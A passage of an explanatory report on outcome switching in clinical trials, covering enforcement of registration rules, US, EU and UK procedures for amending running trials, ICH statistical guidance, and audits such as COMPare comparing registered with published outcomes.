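| Journals' registration rule | Editors of each journal | Refusal to consider the paper |
| US law on registration and results | FDA and federal research funders | Fines; withheld grant money |
| CONSORT | Editors of journals that endorse it | None fixed; an editor can demand corrections or reject the paper |
| SPIRIT | Funders, ethics committees and journals that adopt it | None fixed; a reviewer can send the protocol back |

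A journal's penalty for improper registration works only if other journals apply it too. Blanco and colleagues followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Most were registered late, typically by about six months, and 23 had no registration. Other journals eventually published 155 of the 176 trials (88%), and 96 of those appeared in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE rule.

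ICMJE allows rare exceptions, but authors must then say in the paper when they registered and why they were late. Only about a sixth of the published papers disclosed the late registration. Some researchers may not have understood the rule. Of 72 who had registered late and answered *The BMJ*'s question about it, 60 wrongly said they had registered in advance. The sample shows that a refusal by one journal seldom keeps such a trial out of print, but it cannot show how common late registration is because it includes only trials that editors at one journal had flagged.

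CONSORT has no enforcement body. All five journals audited by Goldacre and colleagues endorsed it, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* told the auditors that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. Editors at several journals seemed unaware that CONSORT allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the change. ICMJE makes authors rather than editors responsible for explaining any discrepancy between the results in a registry and those in a paper.

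The US law has the heaviest penalties on paper. The Act allows a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each day that a violation continues beyond 30 days after official notice. Both amounts rise with inflation. Federal funders must also withhold remaining grant money if a trial they support has failed to post required results. FDA has been slow to use its powers, and sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021, more than four years after the rule took effect. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* still described "a strong body of evidence showing the lack of access to trial results", despite the growth in registration. That judgement covers trials worldwide, including many outside the reach of US law.

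## How regulators handle changes to a running trial

Registries and reporting guidelines can expose a changed outcome, but usually only after the sponsor has made the change. Drug regulators and ethics committees can step in earlier. Except in an emergency, sponsors of drug trials in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom must get approval from at least one outside body before changing an important part of a running trial.

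### The United States

To test an unapproved drug on people, a company normally needs an investigational new drug application in effect with FDA. The application contains the protocol of each trial, and section 312.30 of the US drug rules sets out when the company must file a protocol amendment. In a phase 1 trial, the company must file one only for changes that significantly affect participants' safety. In phase 2 and 3 trials, which test whether the drug works, it must also file one for changes that significantly affect the scope of the investigation or the scientific quality of the study.

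The rule's examples include a higher dose, a new or abandoned control group, and the loss of a safety test, but none is a change of outcome. Still, if the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial moved its primary outcome from week 12 to week 6, it would change the question the trial answers, and it could hardly claim that this had no bearing on scientific quality.

The sponsor may make the change without waiting for FDA's approval once it has sent FDA the amendment and the institutional review board has approved it, in either order. FDA can object later and, in serious cases, stop the trial by ordering a clinical hold. A sponsor that wants FDA's opinion has to ask for it and list its questions.

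The amendment can be short. It needs "a brief description of the change", the date and number of the submission that contained the protocol, and a reference to any technical information supporting a clinically significant change. The sponsor does not have to say whether anyone has seen results by group. However, every submission has a serial number, so FDA staff reviewing the finished trial can put the amendments in order and compare their dates with the date of unblinding.

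To remove an apparent immediate hazard to patients, the sponsor can change the trial first and notify FDA and the review board afterward. For example, if several patients faint, it can cut the dose the same day.

Outsiders don't see these filings while the trial is running, so they have to rely on ClinicalTrials.gov. Sponsors usually need to update their entries there only once a year. But if a sponsor communicates an amendment to participants, it must update the affected fields within 30 days of the first review board's approval, according to NLM, the US library that runs the registry. A switch from week 12 to week 6 might not trigger this deadline, because staff already take both readings and the sponsor may have nothing new to tell participants.

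### The European Union

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), a substantial modification is any change likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on "the reliability and robustness of the data". A new primary outcome will usually meet the second criterion. The sponsor needs approval before making such a change, and its application must show the old and new wording in tracked changes, with an explanation.

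One country, the reporting member state, leads the assessment of scientific questions for all the countries where the trial is running. Each country separately assesses local matters such as consent forms and payments to participants. If the sponsor of the blood-pressure trial applied on June 1 to change its outcome, the European Union's time limits would work out as follows:

- June 7: the reporting state confirms that the application is complete.
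- June 26: it circulates a draft assessment.
- July 8: the other states finish commenting.
- July 15: the reporting state issues its final report.
- July 20: each state notifies the sponsor of its decision.

A request for more information can extend the review by up to 31 days. For gene and cell therapies and some biotechnology products, the reporting state can take another 50 days to consult experts.

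If the reporting state rejects the change, the rejection applies everywhere. If it accepts the change, another state can reject it only on limited grounds, such as concerns about safety or data that it raised during the review. A state must also reject the change if an ethics committee whose opinion covers the whole country has objected. Assessors must have no financial or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and they declare their financial interests every year.

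The regulation also sets a default outcome for most cases in which an authority doesn't respond. If the reporting state does not respond by June 7, the application counts as complete. If a country misses the July 20 deadline, the conclusion of the final report becomes its decision. When a change concerns only local matters, a country that misses its deadline approves the change by default. But there is no automatic approval if the reporting state never finishes its report. An application lapses if the sponsor doesn't answer a request for information within the set period of up to 12 days.

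Sponsors must take urgent safety measures without waiting for approval and report them within seven days. A member state with good grounds to think that a trial no longer meets the rules can suspend it, revoke its authorisation or require the sponsor to modify it.

The EU keeps applications and decisions in a database that is public by default, with exceptions for personal data, commercially confidential information and some other material. An outsider may therefore find that a change occurred without being able to read all the reasoning behind it.

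These rules may change soon. According to RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act*, a proposed EU law would shorten approval times for trials, and the European drug industry's federation wants them cut further. A working party of the Council of the EU (2026), which represents member states' governments, scheduled talks on the amendments for July 2026.

### The United Kingdom

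The UK's amended regulations came into force on April 28, 2026. *Clinical trials for medicines*, the official guidance on modifying a trial, divides changes into four classes:

| Class | What it covers | What the sponsor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Route A substantial | Changes likely to have a substantial impact on safety, rights or data | Get approval after a full review |
| Route B substantial | Changes on a fixed list, if the sponsor knows of no significant new safety concern | Get approval, which the regulator gives automatically |
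| Important detail | Administrative changes, such as new contact details | Notify the authorities afterwards |
| Minor | Everything else | Keep a record |

The sponsor decides how to classify a change. For a substantial modification, it must justify its choice of route in the cover letter, and the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), can reject a claim that the change qualifies for Route B. A change to the primary outcome that significantly affects the trial's scientific value fits the definition of Route A. If a change is extensive enough, the sponsor should apply for approval of a new trial.

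For Route A, the MHRA and the ethics committee take up to seven days to confirm that the application is complete, then issue a joint decision within 35 days. If they reject the change, the sponsor can respond once, within 60 days, and receives a final answer 10 days later, which it can appeal. The sponsor must supply a marked-up copy of any document it changes and justify each substantial change. It must also list minor changes it has already made, even unrelated ones, which makes it harder to alter a protocol in many small, unreported steps.

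Route B is faster because the MHRA only checks that the change is on the list. It has 14 days to do so, and in a pilot it took an average of seven, according to MedRegs' *Route B substantial modifications* (2026), a post on the agency's blog. If an ethics committee's opinion is needed, its review can still take the full 35 days.

One item on the list could cover a change of primary outcome. Unless the trial is the first to test the drug in humans, a change qualifies if regulators in the European Economic Area or the United States have already approved it based on the same documents. For the United States, the sponsor only has to confirm that 30 days have passed without a clinical hold. A sponsor could therefore change the primary outcome of a UK trial without a full MHRA review if the FDA had not objected, although the MHRA can still choose to review any Route B application in full.

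Sponsors can make urgent safety changes before they have approval. The MHRA and the ethics committee can also require changes to protect participants or keep the trial scientifically valid, normally with at least seven days' notice. The law now requires sponsors to register trials and publish a summary of results within 12 months of completion, according to *Final guidance to accompany updated clinical trials regulations is published*, from the HRA, which oversees research ethics committees in England.

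### International guidance on changing an outcome

A regulator can let a sponsor change a trial without having to accept the result. Regulators judge finished trials using statistical guidelines from ICH, the international body of regulators and drug companies. The main guideline, E9, which ICH adopted in 1998, says a trial should generally have one primary outcome, which the sponsor specifies and justifies in the protocol. E9 treats redefining that outcome after unblinding as almost always unacceptable, because the resulting bias is hard to assess. This is stricter than CONSORT, which only requires authors to declare the change and give a reason.

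E9 allows more changes before unblinding. Statisticians may check the pooled data for problems, such as missing readings, and revise the analysis plan. If this leads them to change a main feature of the protocol, the sponsor should write an amendment. The sponsor should also formally record when it finalised the plan and when it broke the blind, so that a reviewer can confirm the order.

In 2019 an ICH addendum, E9(R1), introduced the estimand, a precise description of the treatment effect a trial is meant to estimate. It covers the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure that compares the groups, and the handling of events such as patients stopping their pills. Suppose a third of the patients in the blood-pressure trial have stopped by week 12. The sponsor could use everyone's readings, including those from patients who stopped, to estimate the effect of prescribing the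 drug. Or it could estimate what the readings would have been if everyone had kept taking it. Both analyses use the change in systolic pressure at week 12, but they could give very different results. Under the addendum, a sponsor that switches between them has changed its estimand and should normally amend the protocol, even though the outcome has the same name.

### Planned and unplanned changes

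ICH's draft guideline E20 deals with adaptive designs, in which the protocol allows specified changes after an interim analysis (a look at the data while the trial is running). It covers five kinds of change in detail, none of which is a change of primary outcome: stopping early, changing the number of participants, concentrating on a subgroup of patients, choosing between treatments or doses, and changing how the trial allocates participants to groups.

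Before the trial starts, the sponsor should specify when interim analyses will take place, what may change, which statistical methods it will use and what rule it expects to follow. If the estimand may change, for example from the effect in all patients to the effect in a subgroup, the protocol should define each possible estimand in full.

The rule need not be rigid. ICH gives the example of a trial that starts with two doses and plans to continue with whichever works better. If the interim analysis finds that they work about equally well but the higher dose causes an unexpected safety problem, following the rule strictly could harm patients. ICH therefore recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the people making the decision depart from the rule for a good reason.

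E20 does not cover unplanned changes, such as an amendment that a monitoring committee proposes because of unexpected interim results. It also excludes changes based entirely on evidence from outside the trial. The most contested changes fall into these two groups, so regulators have to judge them case by case.

ICH released the draft for consultation in June 2025, and FDA published it that September, labeled "Not for implementation". Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final version. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies and industry groups objected to having to justify adaptive designs, which they said would take more effort than justifying ordinary ones. The extra effort is arguably warranted, because an adaptive design can easily raise the error rate.

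### Independent data monitoring committees

In a long trial of a treatment for a serious disease, somebody needs to compare the groups' results before the trial ends, because the treatment may be killing people or may be so effective that it is wrong to withhold it. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee does this, typically made up of a few doctors and at least one statistician. A statistician who is not involved in running the trial prepares the figures for the committee. The committee discusses them in private and recommends that the sponsor continue, modify or stop the trial, normally without revealing the results.

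The committee is kept separate from the sponsor because a sponsor that knew the interim results could choose a new outcome to suit them. Doctors who heard that the drug was outperforming placebo might stop enrolling patients, to spare them the chance of getting placebo, or might interpret borderline measurements differently. Under E9, the staff who run a trial should not know its interim results, and the committee should keep records of its meetings, including the results it saw, for reviewers to inspect after the trial.

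The committee's knowledge also limits what it can properly recommend. It can advise stopping early because the protocol normally contains a stopping rule whose error rate statisticians have calculated in advance. They have made no such calculation for a new primary outcome that the committee proposes after seeing how the groups compare. For planned adaptations, ICH advises sponsors to discuss the rules in detail with the committee and confirm that it supports them.

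Even a recommendation that includes no data can reveal results. Suppose the protocol contains a formula for enlarging the trial if the drug's apparent effect is small. A sponsor that knows the formula and hears that the target has risen from 600 patients to 900 can work out roughly what effect the committee saw. One solution is to keep the exact formula in a document that only the committee and its statistician can read.

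### Special Protocol Assessment

A regulator can change the standard too, for instance by accepting an outcome when a trial starts and rejecting it years later. Since 1997, US law has given sponsors some protection against this through the Special Protocol Assessment. Before the trial begins, the sponsor asks FDA to agree to its design and size, and FDA puts any agreement in writing. The agreement covers critical elements of the design, such as the outcomes and the planned analyses. It doesn't guarantee approval, which still depends on the results.

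If FDA does not accept the design, it sends a "No Agreement" letter. The sponsor can then run the trial anyway, reply in writing, or ask for a meeting (CenterWatch, *FDA Releases Final Guidance for Special Protocol Assessments*).

FDA's early guidance on the procedure set out the only two situations in which the agreement may change once the trial has begun. The sponsor and FDA can agree to a change in writing, or the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug can determine that "a substantial scientific issue essential to determining the safety or effectiveness of the drug" has emerged since testing began.

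The agreement only partly protects the sponsor, because FDA decides whether an issue is substantial. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Revises Guidance on Special Protocol Assessments, Attempts to Reduce Uncertainty*, FDA can withdraw even if the sponsor ran the trial as planned and met its objectives, for example because of a "paradigm shift in disease diagnosis or management". FDA withdrew from its agreement on Amarin's drug icosapent ethyl after deciding that lower triglycerides (fats in the blood) were no longer acceptable evidence of lower heart risk. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Special Protocol Assessment Draft Guidance Adds Biosimilars* reports that FDA has repeatedly said that these agreements do not bind it.

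Still, FDA is not supposed to rescind an agreement just because it now prefers a different design, and it rarely rescinds one for any reason. CenterWatch reports that FDA had rescinded fewer than 1% of more than 1,000 agreements since 1997.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Trigger | Who must approve | Timing | Emergency exception | Public visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protocol amendment (phase 2 or 3) | Significant effect on safety, scope or scientific quality | Review board; FDA only has to receive it | No fixed wait for FDA | Act at once, then notify FDA and the board | Registry update, within 30 days if the sponsor tells participants of the change, otherwise usually yearly |
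| EU substantial modification | Likely substantial impact on safety, rights or data | Each member state concerned, including ethics review | About 49 days; 80 if the reporting state asks for information | Act at once, then notify within 7 days | Public database, with exceptions for confidential material |
| UK Route A | Likely substantial impact on safety, rights or data | MHRA, ethics committee or both | Up to 42 days for a first decision | Urgent safety measures can precede approval | Public registration; results summary within 12 months of the trial's end |
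| UK Route B | Change on a fixed list, with no known significant new safety concern | MHRA automatically; ethics committee where needed | Up to 21 days, or 42 with ethics review | Same as Route A | Same as Route A |
| Change to a US Special Protocol Assessment | Sponsor or FDA wants different terms after the trial begins | Both in writing, or FDA alone for a substantial scientific issue | No fixed limit | None specific; the rules on protocol amendments still apply | No duty to publish the agreement during the trial |

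## Audits comparing planned with published outcomes

Ethics committees keep the protocols and amendments they approve, which gave researchers an early way to measure outcome switching. In 2004, *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, by Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, compared protocols that two Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995 with the papers that followed. Of 274 randomised trials, 102 had led to a journal article, and 82 of those had a stated primary outcome in the protocol or the paper. In 51 of the 82 (62%), the primary outcome differed in a major way between the protocol and the paper. Some papers omitted the planned primary outcome or no longer treated it as primary, others made a non-primary outcome primary, and in 11 trials the paper had a primary outcome that was not in the protocol.

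Chan and colleagues compared published outcomes with the latest amended protocol, so they did not count changes submitted to the committee as discrepancies. Only two trials had formally amended a primary outcome.

Papers were also more likely to report significant results in full. Chan and colleagues counted an outcome as fully reported if the paper gave enough data for other researchers to pool it with results from other trials, which a p-value alone does not allow. For measures of benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high if the result was significant. At that ratio, a paper that fully reported half of its non-significant outcomes, for example, would fully report about 71% of its significant ones. For measures of harm, the ratio was 4.7, though only 18 trials had suitable data and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12.

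### From committee files to registry histories

Registries later let anyone compare planned with published outcomes without access to a committee's files. Jones, Keil and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 27 studies that made this comparison. In the median study, the published primary outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials. The rate in individual studies ranged from 0% (0 of 66 trials) to 100% (1 of 1 trial).

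One of the larger studies in the review, of cardiology, rheumatology and gastroenterology trials published in 2008, also found discrepancies in 31% (46 of 147). The study started with 323 trials but excluded more than half because their registration was missing, too late or too vague. The effect of the change was clear in only 23 of the 46 cases, and in 19 of those it favoured a significant result.

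Late registration can also hide a switched outcome, because a sponsor can copy the outcome from its draft paper into the registry. This may be why the median discrepancy rate was higher, at 41%, in the eight studies that compared papers only with outcomes registered in advance.

Newer studies have not changed the average much. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* reports a changed primary outcome in 130 of 389 trials (33%). *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled research published through 2019, mostly on clinical trials. *Discrepancy review*, which summarises the results, puts the average discrepancy rate between 29% and 37% for primary outcomes and between 50% and 75% for secondary ones. But the same analysis implies that a new study of primary outcomes could find a rate anywhere from 10% to 68%.

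Most of these studies compared the paper with a single version of the registry entry. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes*, instead followed each entry through its whole history. They examined 1,746 published randomised trials that German university medical centres had completed between 2009 and 2017. In 393 of them (23%), the registered primary outcome changed after the trial began. In 142 (8% of all the trials), the change was major, meaning that a primary outcome was added, dropped or swapped with a secondary one.

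Holst and colleagues then read the papers from a random sample of 292 trials. In 120 (41%), the primary outcome in the paper differed from the latest registry entry, and in 54 (18%) the difference was major. In another 41 trials (14%), the paper matched the latest entry, but the entry itself had changed since the trial began. A reviewer who checked only the current entry would have missed the changes in those 41 trials, just as a reader of an AI developer's current safety framework can't see what an earlier version required. Altogether, 161 trials had some change, and only two of their papers mentioned it.

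The results of two other recent audits look even worse. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* (Stoll, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) examined journal articles and preprints (papers posted before peer review) on trials from the first months of the pandemic. Only 27 of 63 journal articles (43%) and 13 of 53 preprints (25%) reported primary outcomes consistent with the registry. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* (Forbes, Lackey and colleagues, 2026) found substantive changes to the registered outcomes in 51 of 54 trials (94%).

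### Why the rates run from 8% to 94%

Most of this range comes from what the auditors chose to count. Holst and colleagues would have called the switch from week 12 to week 6 in the blood-pressure example minor, because they treated every change of timing as minor. Forbes and colleagues would have called it moderate, and it would have counted as major in *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes*, an audit of trials in gastroenterology and hepatology journals.

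That audit found major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials (27%), and 32 of the 76 were differences in timing. Without those, the rate would have been 15%, close to the 18% that Holst and colleagues found when they compared papers with registry entries. Timing differences were even more common in a study of pain trials that Jones and colleagues reviewed, affecting 38 of 79 trials. No other kind of discrepancy in that study affected more than six.

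Forbes and colleagues used one of the broadest definitions of a substantive change. They compared the first version of each registry entry with the latest, included secondary outcomes, and counted added detail, which often improves an entry. Researchers had added detail in 33 of the 54 trials. They had made high-impact changes, such as adding, dropping or redefining a primary outcome, in 26 trials (48%). That rate is still high, but the sample is small and every trial in it had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov. Posting results involves describing each outcome in a set format, which probably led to some of the late edits.

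The COVID-19 figures depend heavily on the denominator. Stoll and colleagues could not judge consistency for 20 of the 63 journal articles because the registry entry did not fully define the outcome. Of the other 43, 16 (37%) were inconsistent, not far from the usual third. The 27 consistent articles make up 43% of all 63, but the remaining 57% is not the rate of switching because it includes the 20 articles with vague registrations.

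Audits can also count it as a discrepancy when a paper reports an outcome without labelling it primary or secondary. *Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Tinnitus Trials* (van Beurden, van de Beek and colleagues, 2021) found primary-outcome discrepancies in 51 of 67 papers (76%). In 19 papers, the researchers had reported a planned primary outcome without this label. That is poor reporting, but readers can still see the result.

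| Audit | Documents compared | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Latest protocol and paper | Major change to a primary outcome | 51 of 82 (62%) |
| Holst and colleagues | Registry versions after the trial began | Major change to a primary outcome | 142 of 1,746 (8%) |
| Holst and colleagues | Registry versions after the trial began | Any change to a primary outcome, including added detail | 393 of 1,746 (23%) |
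| Holst and colleagues | Latest registry entry and paper | Any change to a primary outcome | 120 of 292 (41%) |
| Stoll and colleagues | Latest registry entry and journal article | Any inconsistency, where the registered outcome was fully defined | 16 of 43 (37%) |
| van Beurden and colleagues | Latest registry entry and paper | Any change to a primary outcome, including timing and missing labels | 51 of 67 (76%) |
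| Forbes and colleagues | First and latest registry entries | Any change to any outcome beyond minor rewording | 51 of 54 (94%) |

Auditors disagree even when they use a fixed definition. When Holst and colleagues compared papers with registry entries, the reviewers' agreement before discussion was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This was partly because 48 of the 292 papers did not clearly name a primary outcome. Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, when the reviewers compared one registry version with another.

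A fair estimate is therefore that about a third of published primary outcomes differ in some way from the registered ones. If only additions, deletions and swaps are counted, the German and gastroenterology audits suggest a rate closer to one in six.

### How COMPare checked 67 trials

These audits reported rates of discrepancy, usually years after the trials had appeared, and did not try to correct individual papers. Goldacre and colleagues set out to do so soon after publication. Their project, COMPare, covered all 67 trials published between October 19 and November 30, 2015 in five journals: the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*.

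For each trial, one researcher looked for a protocol dated before the trial began, or a later one with a change log that made it possible to work out the original outcomes. Only 29 trials (43%) had a public pre-trial protocol, so for the rest the team usually had to rely on the registry. The researcher listed every planned outcome, then checked whether the paper or its appendices reported it and whether it was still primary or secondary as planned. The wording did not have to match. The researcher also looked for new outcomes that the paper did not identify as new. A second researcher checked the list, and a senior academic repeated the whole extraction. Each trial took between one and seven hours.

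The team found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials (87%). This figure covers discrepancies of any kind, not only switched primary outcomes. The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%), and 13 trials (19%) had at least one planned primary outcome that was not reported as primary. The papers correctly reported only 450 of the 818 planned secondary outcomes (55%). They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

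These counts add up to 756 discrepancies, of which only 23 concern a planned primary outcome. The rest are split almost equally between missing or misreported secondary outcomes and undeclared additions.

*Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting*, an earlier audit of 137 trials in five leading journals, found much the same pattern, with discrepancies in primary outcomes in 18% of trials and in other outcomes in 64%. Goldacre and colleagues argued that their method could hardly be too strict, because their figure of 19% was lower than the 31% in the review by Jones and colleagues. The two figures are not quite comparable, because many of the studies in that review also counted papers that introduced a new primary outcome.

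| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Secondary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals* | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 of 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 of 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 of 11 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 of 20 |
| *NEJM* | 22 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 of 20 |
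| All five | 67 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 of 58 |

*Results of COMPare by journal.*

The differences between journals need careful interpretation. The *BMJ*'s 25% for primary outcomes represents one outcome out of four, from three trials. *NEJM* did best on primary outcomes but second worst on secondary ones, partly because its trials had planned about 18 secondary outcomes each, twice as many as trials in *The Lancet*.

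### What the journals did with the letters

For each of the 58 trials, the team sent the journal a letter based on a standard template. Each letter listed the discrepancies and described them as breaches of CONSORT. The team left out speculation about motives and any discussion of whether the changes could hurt patients, so an editor could not reject a letter as a matter of opinion.

The journals published 23 letters (40%). The *BMJ* and *Annals* posted theirs online straight away. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days and in one case 257. It gives readers only two weeks to submit a letter about a paper. *NEJM* and *JAMA* published none. *JAMA*'s editors complained that the letters were repetitive and gave too little detail. The team revised its later letters in response, but *JAMA* did not publish those either.

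Only one of the 58 papers received a formal correction to its reported outcomes, a 149-word notice in the *BMJ*. *Annals* corrected a statement that one trial's protocol was available on request. When the COMPare team had asked for that protocol, the drug company Gilead had replied that it was confidential. In April 2016 *Annals* began to require authors to submit protocols for publication, a change that its editors said they had planned before COMPare raised the issue.

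### The objections from editors and researchers

The editors of *Annals* defended the use of judgement, writing that pre-specification is important but "it is not an altar at which to worship". There is a serious argument for this view, because researchers write a protocol years before the results arrive and have to guess which measures will matter. Some of the outcomes will turn out to be badly chosen, and reviewers who have the whole file are well placed to identify them. A paper that gave equal space to 18 secondary outcomes could make the ones doctors need hard to find. *NEJM* editors replied to four of the letters in identical words, in emails that Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues published in full. They considered each paper consistent with the trial's "scientific and clinical intent" and saw no clinically meaningful discrepancy.

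Goldacre and colleagues answered that CONSORT allows such changes if authors declare them, which takes only a sentence or a line in an appendix. This seems right, so the objection doesn't justify leaving changes undeclared. The editors have a stronger case against the headline figure of 87%, because a trial that omitted one minor secondary outcome needed a letter just as much as one that dropped its primary outcome. The figure therefore shows how common undeclared changes are but gives little indication of how much they matter.

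*NEJM* and *JAMA* also said that they lacked the space to print every outcome. But across the five journals, the papers omitted 367 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 undeclared ones, so they had room for nearly as many results as they left out. The excuse is somewhat better for *NEJM*, whose papers omitted 214 and added 63. However, online appendices have no such limit, and the team counted outcomes that appeared there as reported.

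Several research teams replied to the letters about their trials. The strongest reply came from PATHWAY-2, a trial of drugs for treatment-resistant high blood pressure. Its investigators said that, before unblinding, they had published a detailed analysis plan and every outcome in their paper was on ClinicalTrials.gov. This is a good statistical defence, because a change made before unblinding does not raise the false-positive rate.

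Goldacre and colleagues replied that CONSORT requires trials to declare even changes made before unblinding. They had also found one list of outcomes on ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2015 and a different one in July, and neither matched the protocol of June 2015. If the investigators were right about the dates, the changes probably raised the trial's error rate little or not at all. But having several lists makes that harder to establish, because a team could decide after unblinding which one to treat as the plan. Readers of the paper did not know that anything had changed, so they had no reason to look into it.

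The dispute over time points is harder to settle. One *BMJ* trial measured depression and anxiety at the start and at six later visits over two years. None of those time points was in the original plan, so the team counted each as a separate outcome, which gave 21 undeclared additions. The trial's investigators objected that repeated measurements of the same thing are not separate outcomes, and that counting them separately exaggerates the problem. This one trial accounted for 21 of the 25 undeclared additions in the *BMJ*, and without it the journal would not have had the highest rate of the five. Readings from the same patients are also correlated, so 21 of them give far fewer than 21 independent chances of a fluke.

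Goldacre and colleagues replied that each time point gives researchers another result to choose from. An auditor who merged all visits into one outcome would have missed the switch in the blood-pressure example. Auditors could reasonably keep checking time points separately but report the number of affected trials alongside the number of outcomes.

Some editors dismissed the registries as vague or out of date. *Annals* said it relied mainly on protocols, yet none of its five trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so nobody outside the journal could repeat its checks. An *NEJM* editor wrote that any interested reader could compare the paper with the registry and the protocol. Readers can, but it takes several hours, and few doctors will do it for every paper they read.

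### COMPare's own errors and changes

The team posted its coding sheets for every trial online, which let editors and investigators check the coding and gave them a reason to look for mistakes. Goldacre and colleagues acknowledged two errors among the 756 discrepancies, a rate of 0.26%. In both cases, they had coded an outcome as missing when the paper reported it in the running text, in different words from the plan.

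The true error rate could be higher. Only 20 teams of investigators replied in print, and where *NEJM* and *JAMA* had rejected the auditors' letters about a trial, its investigators had no published criticism to answer. The count also leaves out discrepancies that the auditors failed to notice. They found further misreporting in one *NEJM* trial after the deadline for letters had passed.

*NEJM* gave journalists a document listing six supposed errors in how Goldacre and colleagues had coded a hepatitis C trial. The team rejected all six. In one case the editors were plainly wrong, because they had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended. Another case is more debatable. The registry entry promised a measurement of the virus at "up to 8 weeks", the paper gave results for weeks 2 and 4, and the team coded the planned outcome as unreported. No independent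 referee ruled on the dispute, so the team was in effect judging complaints about its own work, though anyone can check its coding sheets.

COMPare's plan changed too. The team added two outcomes late and declared them as additions: the number of trials with a primary-outcome discrepancy and the number with a public pre-trial protocol. It added the second because some editors had said protocols were more reliable than registries. The team also dropped a plan to send journals corrected results tables because it proved impractical.

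### Motive, knowledge of results and harm to patients

An audit of documents can establish that an outcome changed and that the paper did not mention it. Audits have consistently found that most changes go undisclosed. Holst and colleagues found two disclosures among 161 changed trials, and Forbes and colleagues found that 46 of 51 trials had disclosed nothing in either the registry or the paper. In COMPare, trial researchers had declared only about 14% of the new outcomes as new.

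It is much harder to say why researchers change outcomes. Chan and colleagues asked investigators whether they had left any outcomes out of their papers. Of the 49 who answered, 42 said no, but the documents for all 42 trials showed that they had. Some may have forgotten, since they had planned the trials years before. When investigators gave reasons for omitting measures of benefit, they cited lack of statistical significance, lack of space and lack of clinical importance in 7 of 23 trials each. *Identifying outcome reporting bias in randomised trials on PubMed* lists the same three among the most common reasons. So some researchers admit that they chose what to report by looking at the results, but many investigators did not answer these surveys.

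Evidence conflicts on whether industry-funded trials switch outcomes more often, as they should if commercial interest were the main motive. Of nine relevant studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, eight found no clear difference and one found fewer discrepancies in industry trials. Forbes and colleagues also found fewer high-impact changes in industry trials, while van Beurden and colleagues found more discrepancies. In the German trials, industry sponsors edited their registry entries more often than other sponsors (47% against 14%), but their papers were no more likely to differ from the latest entry. Companies may simply keep their entries more up to date.

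Registry dates give only a rough idea of what researchers knew when they made a change. Ramagopalan and colleagues found that 30% of trials with a registered primary completion date had their primary outcome edited after that date. In the sleep trials, most changes appeared in the registry after the last patient's main measurement, and in more than a third of the changed trials they appeared after the paper was published. An edit made after publication cannot have affected the paper, but it can make the registry match it. Three teams that replied to COMPare said their mistake was failing to update the registry, but updating it would have hidden the discrepancy from anyone who read only the current entry. Holst and colleagues had no record of when each trial's database was locked, so they could not tell which changes came after the researchers had seen the results.

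None of these audits followed patients to see whether a changed outcome led doctors to prescribe a worse treatment. The PATHWAY-2 investigators argued that the advantage of their best drug, spironolactone, was too large to result from selective reporting, and for some trials such an argument will be correct. Readers need the result for the originally planned outcome to test it, but papers often omit that result. Stoll and colleagues tried to work out whether each of 45 discrepancies in the COVID-19 trials had made the treatment look better. Eight had, eight had not, and there was too little information to judge the other 29.

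## Tests of whether the remedies worked

Outcome switching continued after registration and CONSORT were introduced, but the audits can't show whether it would have been more common without them. To find out, researchers need to compare trials that followed a rule with trials that did not, or compare journals that adopt a remedy at randomly chosen times. Few have done either, and of the 89 articles in *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications*, all but 10 were purely observational.

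### Heart trials before and after 2000

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and circulatory disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before their results were published, and none of the earlier ones were.

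Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators in the earlier period could pick their best result and call it primary. The papers for 7 of the 30 earlier trials did not identify a primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If investigators had been free to call those outcomes primary, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the earlier trials' success rate.

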